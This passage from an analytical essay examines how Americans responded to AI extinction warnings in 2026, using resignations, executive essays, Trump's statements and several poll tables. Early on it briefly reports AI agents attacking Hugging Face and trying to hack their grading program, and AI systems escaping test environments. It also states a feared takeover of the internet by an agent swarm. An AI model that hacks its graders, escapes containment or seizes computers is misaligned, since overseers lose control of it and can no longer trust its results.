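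Coxon insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left after four months, two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, but still had equity in OpenAI. Critics suspected both companies of promoting their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would suit them. That suspicion does not fit Coxon well, nor does it easily explain why Hubinger said publicly that his own employer was not clearly on track.

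On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive joined in with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a kind of devoted collective, even trying to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. The essay proposed that every leading company admit outside evaluators with an employee's access, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators immediately. Amodei had signed the extinction statement in 2023, but wrote in the essay that slowing down would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much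 from them.

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed Amodei in public. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had already dismissed AI fears as designed to generate cybersecurity business, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang, however, sells more chips if AI grows without restrictions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the danger worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race.

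President Trump dismissed the warnings on 10 September and said the priority was to stay ahead of China (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). He then blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the investigation into his campaign's ties with Russia and to his impeachment over Ukraine (Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026).

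Two weeks later Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Musk, Huang and other company heads. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the results. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The same day, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*, by the same reporters, quoted his promise not to limit the technology's growth.

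### Why this warning spread

Coxon's argument was not new. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20% after leaving Google in 2023. Lichtenberg also compares the reach of several resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Coxon's had more than 150 million by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026), about 25 times as many as Leike's. View counts can overstate the number of people reached, since one person can look at a post several times.

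Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public was already angry about data centres. Most Americans had come to oppose them by the spring of 2026, so many were willing to listen to a warning about the companies behind them. This explains well why Coxon reached more people than Leike. It is harder to explain why Coxon reached more people than Sharma, who resigned just as opinion on data centres was turning. Between February and September, however, AI systems had broken out of two companies' test environments, a failure of control that nobody could point to in 2023. Coxon told Axios that these incidents had made the danger evident.

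Chance may have mattered too. Lichtenberg cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they come across it, and so repeat it to others. In a related process, an information cascade, people sensibly copy each other. Suppose everyone has a private hunch about whether a danger is real, and hunches are right 70% of the time. People speak one at a time, and the first two say the danger is real. A third person with the opposite hunch should still agree, because two hunches outweigh one, and so should everyone who follows. A thousand people could then agree on the basis of just two hunches. If the danger was initially as likely to be real as not, there is about a 16% chance that they are all wrong.

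A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning. Hubinger and Marks's agreement is some evidence for it, because they knew the work firsthand. But they had worked at the same company as Coxon, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be.

### What people told pollsters

The pollster Public First surveyed Americans for Politico within a week of Coxon's post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. Quinnipiac University published its own poll on 30 September.

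| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico/Public First | Pause because AI is "good enough", or keep developing it for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Politico/Public First | Whether AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it | About half said they do, 26% called it marketing |
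| Quinnipiac, published 30 September, US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac | Which is more worrying, people using AI to do harm or AI agents acting on their own | 52% people, 33% AI agents |
| Quinnipiac | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or none |
| Quinnipiac | What American AI companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

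CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted development slowed but not stopped. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings.

The gap between Politico's 63% (the three answers added up before rounding) and the 53% who told Yahoo/YouGov in October 2025 that AI would probably destroy humanity doesn't show a ten-point rise, because the polls asked different questions. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could reasonably call that a moderate risk and also call the outcome unlikely. The answers at the top of the scale are just as hard to interpret. If the 17% meant what they said, about one American in six was far more pessimistic than Hubinger, whose estimate had made headlines for being so high.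 Many of them were probably choosing the strongest answer to show that they were worried.

Quinnipiac's question was even easier to agree with. To be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, a person need only think it possible and unwelcome. The result was seven points lower than in Quinnipiac's March poll, when 80% said they were concerned about AI, but the March question was about AI in general, so the two figures cannot show a trend.

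Support for a pause depends on what else people can choose. Politico's poll offered a choice between a pause and more development, and 48% chose the pause. When Quinnipiac let people choose to slow development instead, only 30% wanted to stop it. Neither result suggests that the September warnings created new demand for a pause, since a majority had already backed a six-month pause in YouGov's 2023 experiment.

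The two polls suggest that many people believe the company heads' warning without trusting them. About half thought the leaders were sincere, but only 24% had some trust in them. If both polls describe the same public, between a quarter and half of Americans consider the warnings sincere and still don't trust the leaders. These views are compatible. A passenger who believes a driver's warning that the brakes are failing can have less confidence in the driver as a result.

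### Questions that pollsters had asked before

Measuring a change in opinion requires asking the same question before and after the warnings, and few polls did. Quinnipiac asked one in March and again in September, when 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac describes these results as little changed, although the escapes, Coxon's post and Amodei's essay all came between the two polls. Fear of extinction may still have risen, because someone can find a chatbot as useful as ever and become more afraid of its successors.

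Opinion of AI had also been getting more negative before September. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 32% of Americans in August 2025 expected AI's effects on society to be positive. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) found that 26% did in January 2026. With about 1,100 people in each survey, this fall is barely larger than chance could produce, but it is a reason not to attribute the autumn's mood entirely to one resignation.

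Of the poll questions asked repeatedly, YouGov's on whether AI will end humanity is the closest to the warnings. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and stayed level among conservatives. If liberals make up a quarter of adults, their rise alone would add about five points to the national figure. That is a real change, but much smaller than the 27-point rise implied by comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with the 46% of 2023.

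### Cues from politicians

Few people have time to study AI, so many judge a warning by how politicians they already trust respond to it. Political scientists call such responses cues. Following them is often sensible, because a politician who shares a voter's values may well reach the conclusion the voter would have reached after studying the issue. Cues can also turn people against a position when a politician they dislike promotes it. The public tends to move in one direction when leaders of all parties agree, while supporters of different parties tend to move apart when their leaders disagree.

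Trump's "hoax" post was an unusually clear cue. By putting extinction next to the Russia investigation and his impeachment, Trump invited supporters to treat it as another attack by the same opponents, whatever they thought of the technology. Yet YouGov's figures do not show conservatives becoming calmer. If Trump's cues had an effect, they stopped conservatives from growing more worried as liberals did. Alternatively, conservatives may simply have kept their existing views, while liberals grew suspicious of a technology that Trump and his business allies were celebrating.

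The next table shows when left and right diverged. It adds a June 2025 Pew survey, described in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), and an Economist/YouGov poll from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Date | Question | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
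| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 51% of Democrats | 50% of Republicans | 1 |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 |
| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (The Express Tribune) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
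| 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |

The questions differ, so the size of the gap can be compared only between the first and last rows, but its direction is still informative. In Pew's surveys Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, and by June 2025 the two were level. Clearer Thinking, a research group, found in October 2025 that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. By early 2026 Democrats were more concerned about the danger to humanity. The parties had begun to separate months before Coxon resigned, so Trump's posts in September cannot have started it. Earlier cues might have, because Trump was already giving speeches about winning the AI race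 in July 2025. The parties also swapped positions on confidence in AI after the change of president, which fits this explanation.

Independents, who have no party leader to follow, offer a rough way to tell whether the partisan gap comes from Republicans worrying less or Democrats worrying more. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 45% of independents called AI's risks very serious, 8 points below Democrats and 16 points above Republicans. If independents show what people would think without a party cue, about two-thirds of the gap comes from Republicans being less worried. That assumption is doubtful, because many independents lean towards a party and some have left one because of Trump.

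Other differences between left and right could produce the same pattern. In Engagious's July focus groups, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei persuaded liberals but not conservatives, and the same three men were prominent in September. Conservatives may distrust these messengers. They may also like AI more, which could make it seem safer to them through the affect heuristic. In March, 28% of very conservative Americans said they used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal ones (YouGov, 2026). The pattern could also reflect changes in who called themselves liberal between 2023 and 2026.

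Conservatives also heard conflicting messages. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post. Fox News interviewed Coxon, while The Daily Wire, another conservative outlet, wrote of "hysteria". Trump called the danger a hoax, then signed an accord that provided for auditors. This may be why so many Trump voters did not dismiss the danger as he had. In a Public First poll that was still under way when the "hoax" post appeared, 60% of Trump voters said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. 44% of them backed a pause in development, compared with 58% of Harris voters.

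Researchers could test whether Trump's dismissal of the warnings affects Republicans' concern by telling a random half of a group of Republicans about it before asking them all how concerned they are. Without such an experiment, the safest reading is that party loyalty now shapes how worried people say they are, which it barely did in 2023, and that Trump's words in September are at most part of the reason.

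### Priority and action after September

The midterm elections took place on 3 November, eight weeks after Coxon's resignation. In October most Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, but before the election voters still ranked the economy and living costs well above it. AI had been just as low a priority in the summer, in Gallup's open question and in The Argument's poll, where 6% of voters put it in their top two issues. AP-NORC and The Argument asked in different ways, so comparing their polls could miss a modest rise, for example from 6% to 10%. But the autumn figures make it unlikely that alarm had reached anything like the level of 1959, when most Americans named war as the country's most urgent problem.

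The local votes against data centres on the same day were the clearest public action against the industry. But most Americans opposed data centres before September, and little of that opposition was about extinction, so it would be wrong to count the votes as a response to Hubinger.

SmarterArticles claimed on 12 October that the warnings had changed what people believed but that otherwise "Nothing happened." Its evidence supports this only weakly. Its main measure of action is a march of about 300 people past AI companies' offices in London, which the organisers called the largest protest yet about AI safety. But the march took place on 28 February, more than six months before Coxon resigned. The article also emphasises a Gallup survey of Americans' worries in which AI did not appear. Gallup conducted the survey in March and chose the 16 issues it covered, so AI was absent because Gallup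 did not ask about it.

The Future of Life Institute's petition to ban superintelligence opened a year before the September 2026 warnings, so its total number of signatures does not show how many people signed because of those warnings.

Continued chatbot use is weak evidence that people aren't alarmed, though a large boycott would be good evidence that they were. SmarterArticles describes a hypothetical reader who sees Hubinger's estimate and within the hour asks a chatbot to summarise a document. Plenty of people surely did something like this, but it doesn't show that they dismissed the warning, because they would have lost something useful by giving up the chatbot and made no measurable difference to the risk.

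Politicians and companies did more than the public. Sanders and Casar formally introduced their bill on 23 September, and the company heads signed Trump's accord six days later. Some of this may have made public action seem less necessary, just as the test ban of 1963 and the review board in Cambridge calmed people by showing that someone was dealing with the problem. Quinnipiac published its poll the day after the accord, so nearly all respondents must have answered before they could hear of it. The 73% therefore does not measure whether the accord reassured anyone.

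### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest in many problems rises and falls in a regular pattern, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, experts worry about a problem but the public takes little notice. Some dramatic event then alarms people, who are also confident that society can solve the problem if it tries. Next they learn how much money a solution would take or which things they enjoy they would have to give up. Interest declines as some people become discouraged, others grow bored, and others avoid thinking about the problem because it frightens them. By then another issue is usually starting to attract attention. In the end the problem gets only occasional attention, although laws and organisations created when interest was high often continue to operate.

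Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it hurt only a minority, if the arrangements behind it benefited a majority or a powerful few, and if it was not exciting enough to hold an audience for long. Extinction from AI hurts nobody until it happens, and AI is useful to many people and profitable for a few. But AI is exciting, and every new escape or resignation could start the cycle again, as the hot summer of 1988 did for global warming after several quiet years.

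September looks much like Downs's moment of alarm. The argument over what slowing down would sacrifice followed almost immediately, when Trump answered the warnings by saying it would hand victory to China. What came next is less clear. People inside the debate kept talking. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump kept pressing for the new name after issuing an executive order in September. Porter (2026), in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*, reported on 6 November that the president was still praising the "riches" AI would bring. Amodei wrote a second essay proposing principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed on 2 December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But all these people work on AI or govern it, and their interest could outlast the public's by years.

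There is too little evidence to tell whether public concern faded or persisted. AP-NORC found in October that unease about the speed of AI was still widespread a month after the warnings, but its question differed from those asked in September. Three months is also a short time for such a cycle. Fear of nuclear war took years to fall from its 1959 peak, and newspapers still wrote more about global warming in 1989 than they had before the hot summer. Downs gave no timetable, so a quiet December would be equally consistent with a decline and with a lull before the next incident.

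Worry about extinction was high in September and could now fade or last. The priority people gave the issue was low in both June and November, so it may never have risen. Quinnipiac could settle part of the question by asking about human survival again in the same words and comparing the result with its earlier 73%.
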